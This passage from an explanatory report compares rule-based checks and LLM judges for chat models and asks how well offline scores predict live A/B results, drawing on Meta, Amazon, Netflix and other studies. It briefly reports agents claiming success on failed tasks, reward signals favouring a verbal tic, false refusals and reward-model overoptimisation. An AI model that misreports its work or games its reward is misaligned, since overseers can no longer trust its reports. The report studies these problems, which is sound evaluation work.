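Two judge-based measures of the same trait can contradict each other. Meta's judges measured both the share of replies with a preachy tone and the share without one. Between versions 5 and 6, both shares rose, the first from 15.9% to 18.6% and the second from 82.3% to 86.7%. They should add up to 100%, but for version 6 they came to 105.3%. Perhaps the two measures used different prompts or different judge instructions. With a phrase count, the shares of replies with and without the phrase always add up to 100% on the same set of replies.

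Rules also take so little compute that they can run on every reply, which helps in measuring rare faults. If one reply in 10,000 contains a loop, a sample of 1,000 replies sent to a judge will probably contain none. A rule run on ten million replies will find about 1,000, enough to compare two versions of the model.

*From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) tested ways to detect when an AI agent reports success on a task it has failed. A detector based on the structure of the agent's run was 3,364 times as fast as a judge. When each method flagged 10% of runs, the detector caught 72% of the false successes and the strongest judge caught 13%. However, half of the detector's flags were false alarms, and it was more elaborate than a word count. The detector and the judge each caught some failures that the other missed, and their scores correlated at only 0.41, so a developer can catch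 more failures by using both.

A length count can help check a judge for bias towards long replies, because the count itself has no such bias. If a judge favours a new version and the count shows that its replies are 30% longer, the developer knows to correct the win rate. The developer's taste can still affect a rule-based check, because someone has to decide which words to count and whether more of them is good or bad.

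### What the checks have found

Meta used several checks to find faults, then measured the effect of its fixes. To reduce loops, Nie and colleagues identified the prompts that set them off, changed how training treated the end of a reply, and penalised very long replies during reinforcement learning. The rate of loops in live traffic fell by 57.8%. They don't give the starting rate, and the fall would matter much more to users if loops had affected one reply in twenty rather than one in twenty thousand.

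The social chat model also overused expressions such as "OMG" (4.14%), "LOL" (3.3%) and "mind blown" (3.2%), and 37% of its markdown was unclosed or otherwise broken. The team wrote a program that reduced repeated phrases and corrected formatting in the training examples and the prompts for reinforcement learning. Repetitive phrases in live traffic then fell by 60%. Both live results are better evidence of what happens in users' conversations than counts on freshly generated replies, but neither shows whether users became more satisfied.

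Replies in the wrong language also became less common, but the size of the drop depends on the test set. On a set of difficult prompts, Meta cut language mismatches for Hindi speakers from 75% to 1.5%. In its results table, however, the share of Hindi prompts answered in the right language rose from 62.1% in version 13 to 85.6% in version 15, which leaves a mismatch in about one reply in seven. The team had built training examples from failures in live traffic, so the model may have improved most on prompts like those.

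OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how a word count revealed a new verbal habit in ChatGPT. After the launch of GPT-5.1, users complained that the model was overfamiliar, and OpenAI began to look for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had noticed the words "goblin" and "gremlin" in some replies asked for them to be included. Use of "goblin" had risen by 175% and "gremlin" by 52%.

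OpenAI later counted uses of the word "goblin" and traced the habit to an optional "Nerdy" personality, which produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of the mentions. The word was therefore nearly 80 times as common in Nerdy responses as in others. OpenAI also found that the reward signal meant to encourage this personality had favoured replies with creature words in 76.2% of the datasets it examined. Because this automatic grader had been rewarding the habit, its scores would not have revealed the problem.

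The count worked because somebody had already noticed the right words. OpenAI identified raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons as further tics only in a later investigation, which also found that most uses of "frog" were legitimate. To find unexpected habits, a developer can compare how often every common phrase appears in replies from the old and new versions. If the developer tested 10,000 phrases at the usual 5% significance level, about 500 would seem to have changed even if none had, so the developer needs a much stricter cut-off and somebody to read examples.

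### What rules miss

A reply can pass every length, formatting and phrase check and still give the wrong dose of a medicine or make a cruel joke. Rules can detect some words that often appear in preachy or unkind replies, but they can't reliably recognise a preachy or unkind tone.

*Evaluating LLMs as Agentic Workflow Executors in Real-World Customer Support Skills* (Laskar, Singh et al., 2026) compared rule-based checks with LLM judges on the same conversations. Seventeen models handled 500 simulated customer-support cases based on real transcripts. A rule-based checker tested whether the model used every required tool, recovered from any call to an unavailable tool, and ended the conversation. Five LLM judges also assessed whether the model solved the problem, followed the company's procedure, and avoided claiming actions it hadn't taken.

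| Model | Passed by rules | Passed by judges, average | Range across judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 90.6% | 45.0% | 33.8–58.6% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 79.8% | 21.6% | 14.6–31.2% |
| Ministral-8B | 86.8% | 10.8% | 6.6–17.0% |

Ministral-8B ranked above Qwen3.5-9B under the rules but below it under all five judges. Across the 17 models, the two methods' pass rates had a rank correlation of only about 0.43. Part of the gap in absolute rates is built in, because Laskar and colleagues automatically failed any conversation that broke a rule, so the judges' pass rate could not exceed the rules'. The judges are also an imperfect standard, since they agreed with one another at an average kappa of 0.524 and their pass rates for GPT-5.4 differed by almost 25 points. Still, a conversation that used the right tools and came to an end may not have helped the customer.

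Most thresholds are also arbitrary, and the choice of threshold can change which version looks better. Suppose 6% of version A's replies contain an unbroken block of more than 100 words and 1% contain one of more than 200, while the figures for version B are 4% and 2%. Version B looks better with a limit of 100 words, but version A looks better with a limit of 200. Reporting the results at several thresholds would show the developer that fewer of B's replies contain long blocks but more contain very long ones.

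A developer who tracks only average reply length can miss a rise in wall-of-text failures. In Meta's version 13, the average reply shortened from 50.2 to 42.7 tokens, while the rate of these failures rose from 1.3% to 6.8%.

The release with that increase in walls of text was one of Meta's most successful and raised engagement depth by 19.4%, so the alarm didn't identify a worse model. Users may have liked the release for other reasons, or the failures may have been too rare to matter.

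Emoji use is another example. Nie and colleagues report that it spiked notably in versions 11 and 12, and that emoji use and weaker engagement in version 12 led them to change their guidelines and data. But version 11 had raised engagement breadth by 4.47% and depth by 18.2%. Version 12 left breadth almost unchanged and reduced depth by 2.9%, slightly more than the margin of error. An alert for spikes in emoji use would have flagged both versions, so the developer couldn't have used it to decide which one to keep.

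Meta's results table doesn't show the spikes. The share of replies with an emoji was 20.2% in version 10, 15.9% in version 11 and 16.7% in version 12, and the table has no later figures to confirm that emoji use then fell. The discussion gives a change of 238.5% for emojis, but that figure matches the increase in replies with lists, from 3.9% to 13.2%. The comparison between the two versions leads to the same conclusion on either account, since they had similar rates of emoji use but very different results. The table's largest rise in emoji use, from 10.3% to 20.2% in version 10, came with a gain in engagement, although that version also began to send users images they hadn't asked for.

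A rule-based alarm is therefore a reason to read some replies or run another test. It is enough to reject a version only when it flags something hardly any user could want, such as an endless loop.

### Separating the method from the prompts

Running judges on internal prompts and rules on user prompts creates a problem when the results disagree. Suppose a judge finds that a new version's refusal rate has fallen by 6 percentage points on internal prompts. A rule that searches for phrases such as "I can't help" finds that it has risen by 2 points on user prompts. The developer can't tell whether the method or the prompts caused the disagreement, because both differ. The question marks show what is missing:

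| Change in refusal rate | Internal prompts | User prompts |
|---|---|---|
| LLM judge | −6 points | ? |
| Rule-based check | ? | +2 points |

To separate the two explanations, the developer has to measure the same trait with both methods on both sets. Here are four invented results that would fit the original disagreement, and one in which everything agrees:

| Pattern | Judge, internal | Judge, user | Rule, internal | Rule, user |
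|---|---|---|---|---|
| The prompts matter | −6 | +1 | −5 | +2 |
| The method matters | −6 | −5 | +1 | +2 |
| Only the judge on internal prompts differs | −6 | +2 | +2 | +2 |
| Only the rule on user prompts differs | −6 | −6 | −6 | +2 |
| All four agree | −6 | −5 | −5 | −6 |

When the prompts account for most of the gap, both methods show the new version refusing less often than the old one on the internal set and more often on the user set. Of the original 8-point gap, 7 points come from the prompts and 1 from the method. The new version may have improved on testers' borderline requests and become worse on ordinary ones. The results on user prompts are the better guide for a developer interested in users, provided that those prompts resemble current traffic.

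When the two methods disagree about the new version, the judge finds fewer refusals than in the previous version on both sets, and the rule finds more. Perhaps the new version more often writes "I can't help with that" and then offers a useful alternative, which the rule counts as a refusal and the judge doesn't. Someone has to read the replies on which the methods disagree to see whether the alternatives help. The judge is probably closer to the users' view if they do, and the rule is probably closer if they are just polite ways of declining.

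If only the judge on internal prompts shows a fall, the developer may have adjusted the judge's instructions to work well on those prompts without checking them on others. If only the rule on user prompts shows a rise, the phrase list may be matching text peculiar to users' conversations, such as a character singing "I can't help falling in love with you", which isn't a refusal. In both cases, the effect depends on a particular combination of method and prompts, so the gap can't be split cleanly into a part due to the method and a part due to the prompts.

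When all four results agree, the developer has good evidence that the new version refuses less. The results don't show whether users are happier, because no users have seen the new version's replies. Li and colleagues found that five evaluators used at Meta, a mix of judges and rule-based checkers, were poor at predicting the results of live experiments.

Meta's published measures don't fill all four cells for any trait. False refusal comes closest, because a judge scored it on both sets. A difference between judges and rules therefore can't explain why the two rates moved in opposite directions, though the same judge may have made more mistakes on one set than on the other.

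A developer who already has replies to both sets can complete the design with little extra work. The rules take almost no compute, so most of the work is an extra judge run on the user prompts. With 1,000 prompts in each set and refusal rates of around 20%, the difference between the changes on the two sets has a margin of error of about 5 points if the old and new versions' refusals are unrelated, and less if both versions tend to refuse the same prompts. Sets of this size are large enough to detect the 7-point effect of the prompts in the example, but not the 1-point effect of the method.

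## How well offline scores predict live experiments

Users may dislike a new version even when LLM judges and rule-based checks both favour it. A developer can find out how far to trust an offline score by comparing its past forecasts with A/B test results. The score's *predictive validity* is how closely the two match. This comparison tests all the premises behind the score at once, but only for the outcome that the A/B tests measured.

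### What a stand-in measure must satisfy

Medical researchers have long faced a similar problem. It can take years to learn whether a drug prolongs life, so they often measure something quicker, such as blood pressure, and call it a *surrogate*. In 1989 the statistician Ross Prentice proposed a strict criterion for a good one. Applied to chat models, it is

$$P(Y \mid S, V) = P(Y \mid S),$$

where $Y$ is whether the user is satisfied, $S$ is the reply's score and $V$ is the version that wrote it. In other words, users must be equally satisfied with replies that have the same score, whichever version wrote them. The score must also be related to satisfaction. If both conditions hold, a new version can change satisfaction only by changing the scores.

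Improving a surrogate measure can worsen the outcome it correlates with. In the late 1980s, doctors gave heart-attack survivors drugs that suppressed irregular heartbeats, because survivors with irregular heartbeats were more likely to die suddenly. More than twice as many patients died on the drugs as on a placebo.

A judge's score can mislead in the same way. Suppose a new version writes better replies but takes twice as long to deliver them:

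| | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| Replies that the judge passes | 60% | 75% |
| Users satisfied with a passed reply | 80% | 70% |
| Users satisfied with a failed reply | 40% | 30% |
| Users satisfied overall | 64% | 60% |

Within each version, users like passed replies far more than failed ones, so score and satisfaction are correlated. Even so, the new version raises the pass rate by 15 points and lowers satisfaction by 4, because the delay affects users but not the score.

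The economist Susan Athey and three colleagues proposed the *surrogate index*, which combines several short-term measures into one forecast. The developer uses past data to learn how the outcome depends on the measures, predicts the outcome for each case under both versions, and compares the two versions' average predictions. In the example, the old version's data would give a forecast of $0.75 \times 80\% + 0.25 \times 40\% = 70\%$ for the new version, a gain of 6 points instead of a loss of 4.

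Zhao and colleagues, who applied the method to Amazon's chatbot, list three assumptions behind it:

- *Surrogacy*: the update affects the outcome only through the measures in the index. This is Prentice's condition, and the delay breaks it in the example.
- *Unconfoundedness*: nothing else that affects the outcome differs between the cases that got the new version and those that got the old one. Random assignment takes care of this, apart from chance differences.
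- *Comparability*: the measures have the same relation to the outcome in the data that built the index as in the data to which the developer applies it.

Surrogacy is hard to satisfy in software because users respond to much more than the model's text. *Building a Unified Inline Code Editing Model for GitHub Copilot* (2026), by teams at Microsoft, reports that dismissed suggestions per user fell by 22.4% when the editor stopped repeating suggestions that a programmer had ignored. The model stayed the same, so a judge grading its suggestions would not have detected the change.

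### Correlations between conversations

Some published links between automatic scores and outcomes come from comparing conversations or users, not model versions. In *Evaluating AI Agents at Production Scale* (Kryzhanouski, 2025), a start-up whose product generates mobile apps had GPT-4 score each user's messages from −10 for "completely stuck" to +10 for preparing to publish. The scores correlated at 0.67 with whether users were still using the product 30 days later, compared with 0.34 for satisfaction surveys. The article gives no sample size. Users who are about to publish an app have reasons to stay that are unrelated to the model, so the correlation doesn't show that a version with better scores would keep more users.

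Comparing judge scores with business outcomes can mislead when the chats come from different kinds of sellers. In *Criterion Validity of LLM-as-Judge for Business Outcomes in Conversational Commerce*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 4.6 grade a Chinese matchmaking platform's sales chats with parents seeking a spouse for their adult children. In a pilot of 14 chats, higher scores went with fewer sales. The researchers attribute most of this negative correlation to the difference between sellers, because the pilot mixed human and AI sellers and none of the AI's chats led to a sale.

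In a larger sample of 60 chats, all with human sellers, the average score had a correlation of 0.27 with a purchase. Because the sample is still small, the 95% interval is wide, from about 0.02 to 0.49. The rubric's seven criteria also differed widely in how strongly they correlated with a purchase, with 0.37 for finding out what the parent needed and 0.02 for remembering earlier details. Weighting the criteria equally therefore diluted the useful ones.

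To learn whether a score predicts the effect of a model change, a developer needs past experiments that each have an offline prediction and a live result.

### Meta's 27 experiments

Li and colleagues assembled such a collection for a conversational assistant at Meta. It contains 489 comparisons from 27 experiments, each between one candidate and the control in the same test. Their scorer is a trained classifier, not an LLM judge, and the outcome is engagement over seven days, not satisfaction. A forecast and its test work as follows:

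1. The candidate and the control answer the same 4,832 prompts.
2. The classifier estimates for each reply how likely the user is to return within six hours. The difference between the two averages is the *raw score*.
3. A formula combines the raw score with three other facts available before the experiment, and forecasts the change in engagement. Li and colleagues call the result the *composite*.
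4. A program redraws the prompts at random 10,000 times and recalculates the forecast, which gives a 95% interval. If the interval excludes zero, the forecast counts as a confident call that engagement will rise or fall. Otherwise the scorer *abstains*.
5. The experiment runs for seven days and produces its own interval. If that interval excludes zero, the live effect counts as clear.

A confident call is correct if the live effect is clear and in the predicted direction. It is a wrong-direction call if the live effect is clear and in the opposite direction. Three figures then summarise the record:

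$$\text{precision} = \frac{\text{correct calls}}{\text{confident calls}}, \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{\text{correct calls}}{\text{clear live effects}},$$

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{correct calls}}{\text{confident calls} + \text{clear live effects}}.$$

F1 is high only when precision and recall are both high. A scorer that makes a prediction only when it is most confident can have high precision but low recall. Making a prediction for every case can raise recall but usually lowers precision.

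Li and colleagues built the formula on earlier experiments, froze it, and then applied it unchanged to two later batches. The second batch, which they treat as the main test, contained 113 comparisons from eight experiments:

| | Raw score | Composite |
|---|---|---|
| Confident calls | 72 | 75 |
| Correct | 24 | 58 |
| Wrong direction | 31 | 0 |
| No clear live effect | 17 | 17 |
| Clear live effects missed by abstaining | 13 | 10 |
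| Precision | 33.3% | 77.3% |
| Recall | 35.3% | 85.3% |
| F1 | 34.3 | 81.1 |

The raw score did slightly worse than guessing. Of the 113 comparisons, 68 had clear effects, so tossing a coin for every comparison would give an average of 34 correct calls and an F1 of about 38. The composite's 17 unconfirmed calls may not all be mistakes, since an experiment can miss a small effect.

All the forecasts predate the experiments, so the outcomes could not have influenced them. But Li and colleagues chose how to analyse the results after seeing them. The comparisons also aren't independent, because several candidates in one experiment often share a control. Resampling whole experiments gives a range of 61 to 93 for the composite's F1.

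### The role of model tier

One of the facts in the formula is whether the candidate belongs to a higher, lower or equal *tier*, meaning a class of model capability. Most of the composite's advantage came from this fact:

| | Comparisons | Clear live effects | Raw score: correct / wrong direction | Composite: correct / wrong direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Different tiers | 35 | 35 | 1 / 31 | 33 / 0 |
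| Same tier | 78 | 33 | 23 / 0 | 25 / 0 |

The composite got 34 more comparisons right than the raw score, and 32 of those were between models in different tiers. In the first of the two later batches, the raw score got all 22 comparisons between tiers wrong, while the composite got them all right. A version of the formula that used only the model's tier, which a developer knows without scoring any replies, also got all 22 right.

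The raw score had looked much better on comparisons between tiers in the experiments before the freeze, where it was right in 57 of 75 and wrong in 6. In the two later batches combined, it was right once and wrong 53 times.

In the first of the later batches, the classifier scored every candidate from a different tier far above its control, but engagement fell every time. Only eight comparisons in the earlier experiments had raw scores at the high end, and the classifier had predicted the wrong direction in six of them. Its good overall record had therefore hidden a failure that became common when the mix of candidates changed. Li and colleagues don't identify what the classifier overrated in these replies.

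The same-tier results matter more to a developer comparing successive versions of one product, and Meta uses the composite mainly to choose among training checkpoints and system prompts of the same tier. In the main test, the composite's F1 within a tier was 66.7, compared with 63.0 for the raw score. Resampling whole experiments gives a gain of between 0 and 11 points, so it is unclear whether the composite is any better than the raw score within a tier.

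The forecasts within a tier do contain some information. The two later batches included 146 such comparisons, 34 of which had a clear live effect. The composite made 54 confident calls and got 25 right, for an F1 of 56.8, compared with about 19 for coin tosses. None of its calls was in the wrong direction, but 29 were on comparisons with no clear live effect. All the correct calls came from the second of these batches. In the first, the composite made 12 confident calls, none of which the experiments confirmed, and missed the one clear effect.

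Abstaining also prevents some errors. In the 286 comparisons from before the freeze, the raw score gave the wrong direction 18 times when it had to choose one every time and 8 times when it could abstain. The composite gave the wrong direction twice, although some of these experiments were used to build it.

There is slight evidence that a simple count can improve a forecast. On 84 of those earlier comparisons, Li and colleagues refitted the formula with fewer ingredients:

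| Ingredients | F1 |
|---|---|
| Tier | 48.2 |
| Tier and formatting | 48.2 |
| Classifier | 63.9 |
| Classifier and tier | 77.7 |
| Classifier, tier and formatting | 82.6 |

The formatting measure is how densely the replies use formatting. Adding it to the tier alone produced no more correct calls, but adding it to a formula with both the tier and the classifier produced about five more. The 84 comparisons come from only four experiments, so this result may not hold elsewhere.

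### Five evaluators already in use

Li and colleagues also tested the five judges and rule-based checkers that teams at Meta were already using. This comparison covered 157 pairs of models from seven experiments and used a different version of the calibrated score.

| Evaluator | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calibrated classifier | 72.7% | 72.1% | 72.4 |
| Raw classifier | 61.0% | 50.0% | 55.0 |
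| A | 44.4% | 49.2% | 46.7 |
| B | 44.3% | 47.5% | 45.8 |
| C | 45.2% | 42.6% | 43.9 |
| D | 21.0% | 13.9% | 16.7 |
| E | 0% | 0% | 0 |

The published rates imply that 122 of the 157 comparisons had a clear live effect. Tossing a coin for every comparison would therefore score about 44, and even the three best of the five scored no higher, or barely higher. Because they could abstain, they may have picked the wrong direction fewer times than a coin would, but the paper doesn't report those counts.

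These results don't show whether developers should prefer judges or rules. Li and colleagues don't say which of the five evaluators are judges and which are rules, so the one that scored zero could be either. They also used software to reconstruct the results for A and B from screenshots of net win rates, so those two scores are approximate. The evaluators may also have had other purposes. For example, a check for broken formatting can work well even if it is useless for forecasting how often people return.

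The raw classifier's lead over evaluator A was within the range that resampling could produce, but the calibrated version's lead of 25.7 points was outside it. The calibrated version was fitted using past A/B tests, and there is no sign that the five evaluators were, so the comparison doesn't show how well a calibrated judge would do.

### Amazon's ratings and judge scores

Zhao and colleagues studied whether an update to Amazon's chatbot had made users more satisfied. Amazon had changed the model and added source articles for one group of questions, which the paper calls Theme 1. They had no randomised test, so they compared February with March in two ways. The direct method used thumbs ratings, adjusted for factors such as the user's role and time at the company. The other method used a surrogate index built from six automatic scores, including whether the sources supported the answer and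 whether the answer covered the whole question.

| Questions | Direct estimate from ratings | Surrogate index |
|---|---|---|
| Theme 1 | −0.362 (200 answers) | −0.029 (1,264 answers) |
| All themes | +0.164 (134 answers) | −0.059 (3,302 answers) |

All four estimates are statistically significant. Both methods show that satisfaction fell on Theme 1, but they show overall changes in opposite directions. Zhao and colleagues trust the index because they suspect self-selection in the ratings.

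The chatbot received more than four times as many questions in March as in February, and users rated a smaller share of the answers, so different people may have rated them. If so, the ratings could have improved while satisfaction fell.

The raw ratings didn't improve. The thumbs-up share was 17% in February and 15% in March, a difference chance could easily explain. The positive direct estimate of +0.164 must therefore come from the adjustments or from the choice of answers. It is based on 134 rated answers from a sample stratified by theme, although Theme 1 alone had 200. So there are good reasons to distrust the estimate without assuming that self-selection caused it.

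The index was trained on the same ratings, so doubts about the ratings can also apply to the index. If people who rate answers have unusual tastes, the index's estimates for everyone else will reflect those tastes. The index removes self-selection bias only if raters and non-raters would react alike to answers with the same six scores, which is the comparability assumption.

Zhao and colleagues also take the index's smaller estimate for Theme 1 as a sign that it corrected for bias, but an index built from weak predictors would give small estimates even without correcting for bias. If the six scores explain little of what users like, even a large change in satisfaction produces only a small change in the forecast.

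The surrogacy assumption is doubtful too. Zhao and colleagues reasonably argue that the version affects users only through observable qualities of its answers, but their six scores don't cover all of those qualities. The scores omit speed and tone, for instance, so a friendlier update could please users even if its scores fell. They argue for unconfoundedness on the grounds that users didn't know which version they had, but that doesn't rule out other changes between February and March, such as the arrival of new users with different questions.

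The proxy may therefore have failed, the ratings may have been misleading, or both. Chance alone would produce agreement in one of two comparisons on average, so the results don't validate the index. Zhao and colleagues later used it to forecast that a revised model would raise satisfaction by 0.029, but they report no live test of that forecast.

### CharacterFlywheel's live record

Meta's social chat model has a longer record of live tests. Nie and colleagues compared each of the eight versions released after launch with the existing model for a week. The table shows the change in engagement, along with the change in the rate of false refusals that an LLM judge found on internal traffic:

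| Version | Engagement breadth | Engagement depth | False refusals, internal traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | −0.4% | +3.5% | −0.5 points |
| 9 | +1.7% | +1.4% | −1.7 |
| 10 | +2.1% | +3.8% | −3.0 |
| 11 | +4.5% | +18.2% | +0.9 |
| 12 | +0.1% | −2.9% | −2.2 |
| 13 | +2.1% | +19.4% | +3.6 |
| 14 | +8.8% | +11.2% | −6.1 |
| 15 | +0.4% | +5.0% | +1.6 |

Nie and colleagues write that seven of the eight versions improved both breadth and depth, but their results show that only six did. Seven versions improved on each measure, but version 8 lost a little breadth and version 12 lost depth. Four versions (10, 11, 13 and 14) had statistically clear gains on both. Nie and colleagues attribute version 12's failure to overfitting to the reward model.

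This is a good record for the development process, but it doesn't test the judges. Nie and colleagues don't report a correlation between judge scores and live results, and eight versions are too few to estimate one reliably. For example, larger falls in false refusals went with larger gains in breadth (a correlation of 0.52) and smaller gains in depth (−0.42), but both 95% intervals include zero by a wide margin.

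Meta also did not release the candidates that scored badly offline, so their effect on users is unknown. If most of them would also have raised engagement, the offline scores contributed little to the selection. Some gains also came from new features, such as image generation on request in version 9. That feature alone raised breadth by 1.7% over a text-only model, and a judge of text replies would not have detected the gain.

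Small tests before the launch give a little more support. In side-by-side comparisons, people preferred versions 2, 3 and 4 to the version before each, but with win rates of only 50.2% to 51.3%. All three also had higher breadth and depth in live tests, and three of those six gains were statistically significant.

### Tests on other products

*SkillChain* (Hu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports one comparison in which an LLM judge's scores and user engagement both improved. It tested Alibaba's shopping assistant, to which shoppers send a photo and ask for similar products, style advice or an explanation. The researchers revised the model's written instructions for handling each kind of request. The judge's average score on 1,000 real requests rose from 65.2 to 72.2 out of 100. In a week-long A/B test with about 80,000 daily users in the test group, the share of answers that people read to the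 end rose by 5.0 percentage points, and the share of users who returned within seven days rose by 1.6 points.

Because the judge had guided the revisions, its scores were almost certain to improve. The live gains were less certain, and they show that improving instructions with a judge's help can also improve engagement. But one success isn't enough to tell how often judge scores and live results would disagree, or whether a seven-point gain in judge score predicts a larger live gain than a two-point one.

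*The Lifecycle of LLM-as-a-Judge for Large-Scale Recommendation Explanations* (Kong, Tan and colleagues, 2026) describes a much larger experiment at Netflix, where LLM judges check short explanations of why a member might like a film or series. If an explanation fails, a model rewrites it up to three times, and the system drops it if it still fails. In a five-week test on tens of millions of members, the explanations raised viewing of unfamiliar titles by 0.2% and sessions in which members found something to play by 0.3%.

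The control group in that test saw no explanations. The result shows that explanations that pass the judges' checks are better than none, but unchecked explanations might have done just as well. A third group with unchecked explanations would have tested whether the judges' checks helped. Kong and colleagues call agreement between judges and people necessary but not sufficient for a benefit to users.

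*A/B Agent* (2026) used a language model to score proposed product strategies and found a correlation of 0.67 between the model's overall scores and A/B results. But a judge that can recognise a sound strategy may be poor at predicting which of two chat replies people will enjoy more.

*Building a Unified Inline Code Editing Model for GitHub Copilot* reports that offline benchmarks don't perfectly predict live results for Microsoft's code suggestions. One offline test compares each suggestion with human-labelled examples and uses an LLM judge when nothing matches. The developers combine offline tests with end-to-end trials, their own testing and A/B experiments, because each shows different aspects of the system's behaviour.

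### Base rates

A judge with no skill can still predict A/B winners with high accuracy if new versions usually win. Dooskin (2026), in *The Judge Knows When It Knows*, tested this by showing Gemini 3 Flash screenshots of two versions of a web page and asking it to pick the one that had won a real test. In the main collection, the changed page had won 257 of 337 decided tests, so always picking the changed page would be right 76% of the time.

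Dooskin, whose company sells such forecasts, reports kappa because following the base rate doesn't raise it. Kappa was only 0.14 over 330 tests. However, 44% of the recorded winners were doubtful because they came from tests without a statistically significant result. For the significant tests alone, kappa was 0.11, with an interval that included zero. The judge agreed more with the doubtful results, perhaps because it judged pages by the same standards as the people who compiled the collection.

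Keeping only the tests on which the judge was most consistent didn't reliably improve its predictions. In the original data, kappa rose to about 0.3 when Dooskin kept the half of the tests on which repeated runs of the judge largely agreed. On new data, Dooskin kept the 33 tests on which the runs were unanimous. The judge was right in 76% of those, while always picking the changed page would have been right in 94%, though 33 tests are too few to rule out some skill. An earlier run had given the same verdict on all 31 of the tests that it shared with this one, including those the judge got wrong.

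The same caution applies to CharacterFlywheel, where always predicting that a new version would increase engagement depth would have been right seven times out of eight. A judge would have to beat that record to show that it adds anything. Where most changes fail, the simple baseline is to always predict failure. Dooskin cites an estimate that only 10% to 20% of the changes tested at experienced companies succeed, so that baseline would be right at least 80% of the time there.

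When most updates succeed, it takes many experiments to show that a judge predicts better than the base rate. If half of all updates succeed and a judge picks the right direction 75% of the time, a developer needs about 30 independent experiments for an 80% chance of showing that the judge does better than a coin flip. If seven in eight updates succeed and the judge is right 95% of the time, the developer needs about 120 to show that it does better than always predicting success. At one release a month, roughly Meta's pace, that would take ten years. Testing several candidates in each experiment is quicker, but candidates that share a control add less evidence than separate experiments would.

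## What happens when models are selected and trained on the score

Premise 5 is that a score stays related to user satisfaction after the developer starts using it to choose and train models. Selection weakens the relation because the best score among the candidates is usually due partly to luck. Training also weakens it, by moving the model's answers towards those that the scorer overrates.

### Picking the luckiest checkpoint

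Suppose 20 checkpoints are equally good, and each one's measured score has a random error with a standard deviation of one point. The largest of 20 such errors is 1.87 on average, so the winner looks about 1.9 points better than it is, although choosing it gained nothing. The overstatement grows slowly with the number of candidates:

| Equally good candidates | 2 | 5 | 10 | 20 | 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
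| Average overstatement of the winner (points) | 0.56 | 1.16 | 1.54 | 1.87 | 2.04 |

An ordinary confidence interval doesn't account for picking the best of many candidates. If a candidate is only as good as the old version, the 95% interval for the difference in their scores still has a 2.5% chance of lying wholly above zero. With 20 such candidates and independent errors, there is about a 40% chance that at least one will look clearly better.

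In practice, checkpoints share some of their error. If the old version happens to do badly on the chosen prompts, every checkpoint looks better, but this doesn't affect which checkpoint wins. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (Hu and Tang, 2026) reports experiments in which 44% to 60% of the error variance was specific to each candidate. A win rate from 1,000 comparisons has a standard error of about 1.6 points. If half of the error variance is specific to each checkpoint, the highest-scoring of 20 equally good checkpoints looks, on average, about 2.1 points better than it is.

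Real checkpoints differ in quality, so picking the top scorer usually gains something. If true quality has a standard deviation of $s$ and the checkpoint's own error one of $e$, and both are normally distributed, the real share of the winner's lead over the average checkpoint is

$$\frac{s^2}{s^2+e^2}.$$

Suppose a team picks the highest-scoring of 20 checkpoints, and true quality and measurement error each have a standard deviation of one point. The winner can be expected to score 2.6 points above average but be only 1.3 points better. If the standard deviation of true quality is half a point instead, the winner can be expected to score 2.1 points above average but be only 0.4 points better. Checkpoints from the same training run are often very similar, so much of the winner's lead may be measurement error.

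### Reusing the same prompts

The overstatement can grow when a team keeps using the same prompts to make its choices. Hu and Tang studied a loop in which a language model repeatedly rewrites its own instructions. Each round, it proposes four new versions, and the best one replaces the current instructions if it scores higher on a fixed set of questions. They also scored the instructions on 600 questions that the loop never used. The questions had known answers, so the scores didn't depend on a judge's taste.

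When the loop selected rewrites using 16 questions, its final score was 13 to 20 points higher than its accuracy on the unused questions. With 256 questions, the gap was 1 to 5 points. After the first round, only 4% to 39% of the proposed rewrites were real improvements, so there were many chances for the loop to select a rewrite that scored higher only by luck.

Chat developers often test on thousands of prompts, so their error should be smaller, but the gains they are looking for are smaller too. An overstatement of one point would be larger than most of the gains people saw between Meta's first few versions.

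Developers can overfit the judge in the same way. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026), a team adjusted a judge's prompt on 15 code directories until its labels exactly matched the human ones 80% of the time. On the full suite of 54 repositories, the same prompt produced exact matches 51.9% of the time. A judge's agreement with the labels used to improve it is therefore poor evidence of how well it agrees with people on new data.

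Scoring the winning checkpoint again on fresh prompts removes the part of its score that came from luck on the old ones, but leaves any systematic error in place. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (2026) gives a mathematical example in which splitting the data doesn't help, because the predictive model is wrong about the option that looks best. Similarly, a judge that overrates bullet points will overrate a checkpoint that uses many of them, on fresh prompts as well as old ones.

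### Training until the scorer is wrong

Training can produce answers unlike any the developer used to check the scorer, while selection only chooses among existing models. The standard demonstration is *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022), which used a large reward model in place of human labellers because human labels are expensive. The researchers trained smaller reward models on the large model's preferences, then optimised a language model against the smaller models. The smaller models' scores for the language model's answers kept rising, while the large model's scores rose at first and then fell.

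For the simplest kind of optimisation, which samples many answers and keeps the one with the highest score, the large model's score followed

$$R(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d).$$

Here $d$ measures how far the answers have moved from the original model's. It is the square root of the KL divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. The constant $\alpha$ sets the initial gain, and $\beta$ sets how quickly the scorer's errors cancel it. If $\alpha$ is 1 and $\beta$ is 0.2, the true score peaks at 1.25 when $d$ is 2.5 and falls back to zero when $d$ is 5.

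Gao and colleagues attribute this fall mainly to answers outside the reward model's training data. If longer answers were always better in that data, for instance, the reward model may go on rewarding length after it has stopped helping. They don't attribute the fall to random error alone because, if the scorer's error were independent, normally distributed noise, the true score would keep rising, only more slowly than the measured one.

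More preference labels help, but slowly. According to Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, the attainable gain grows roughly with

$$\sqrt{\min(\log M,\ K)},$$

where $M$ is the number of labelled comparisons and $K$ is the KL divergence the developer allows. Going from 1,000 comparisons to a million doubles $\log M$, so it raises the attainable gain by about 41%. Training harder without more labels eventually gains nothing and may do harm.

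### Training on LLM judges and rubrics

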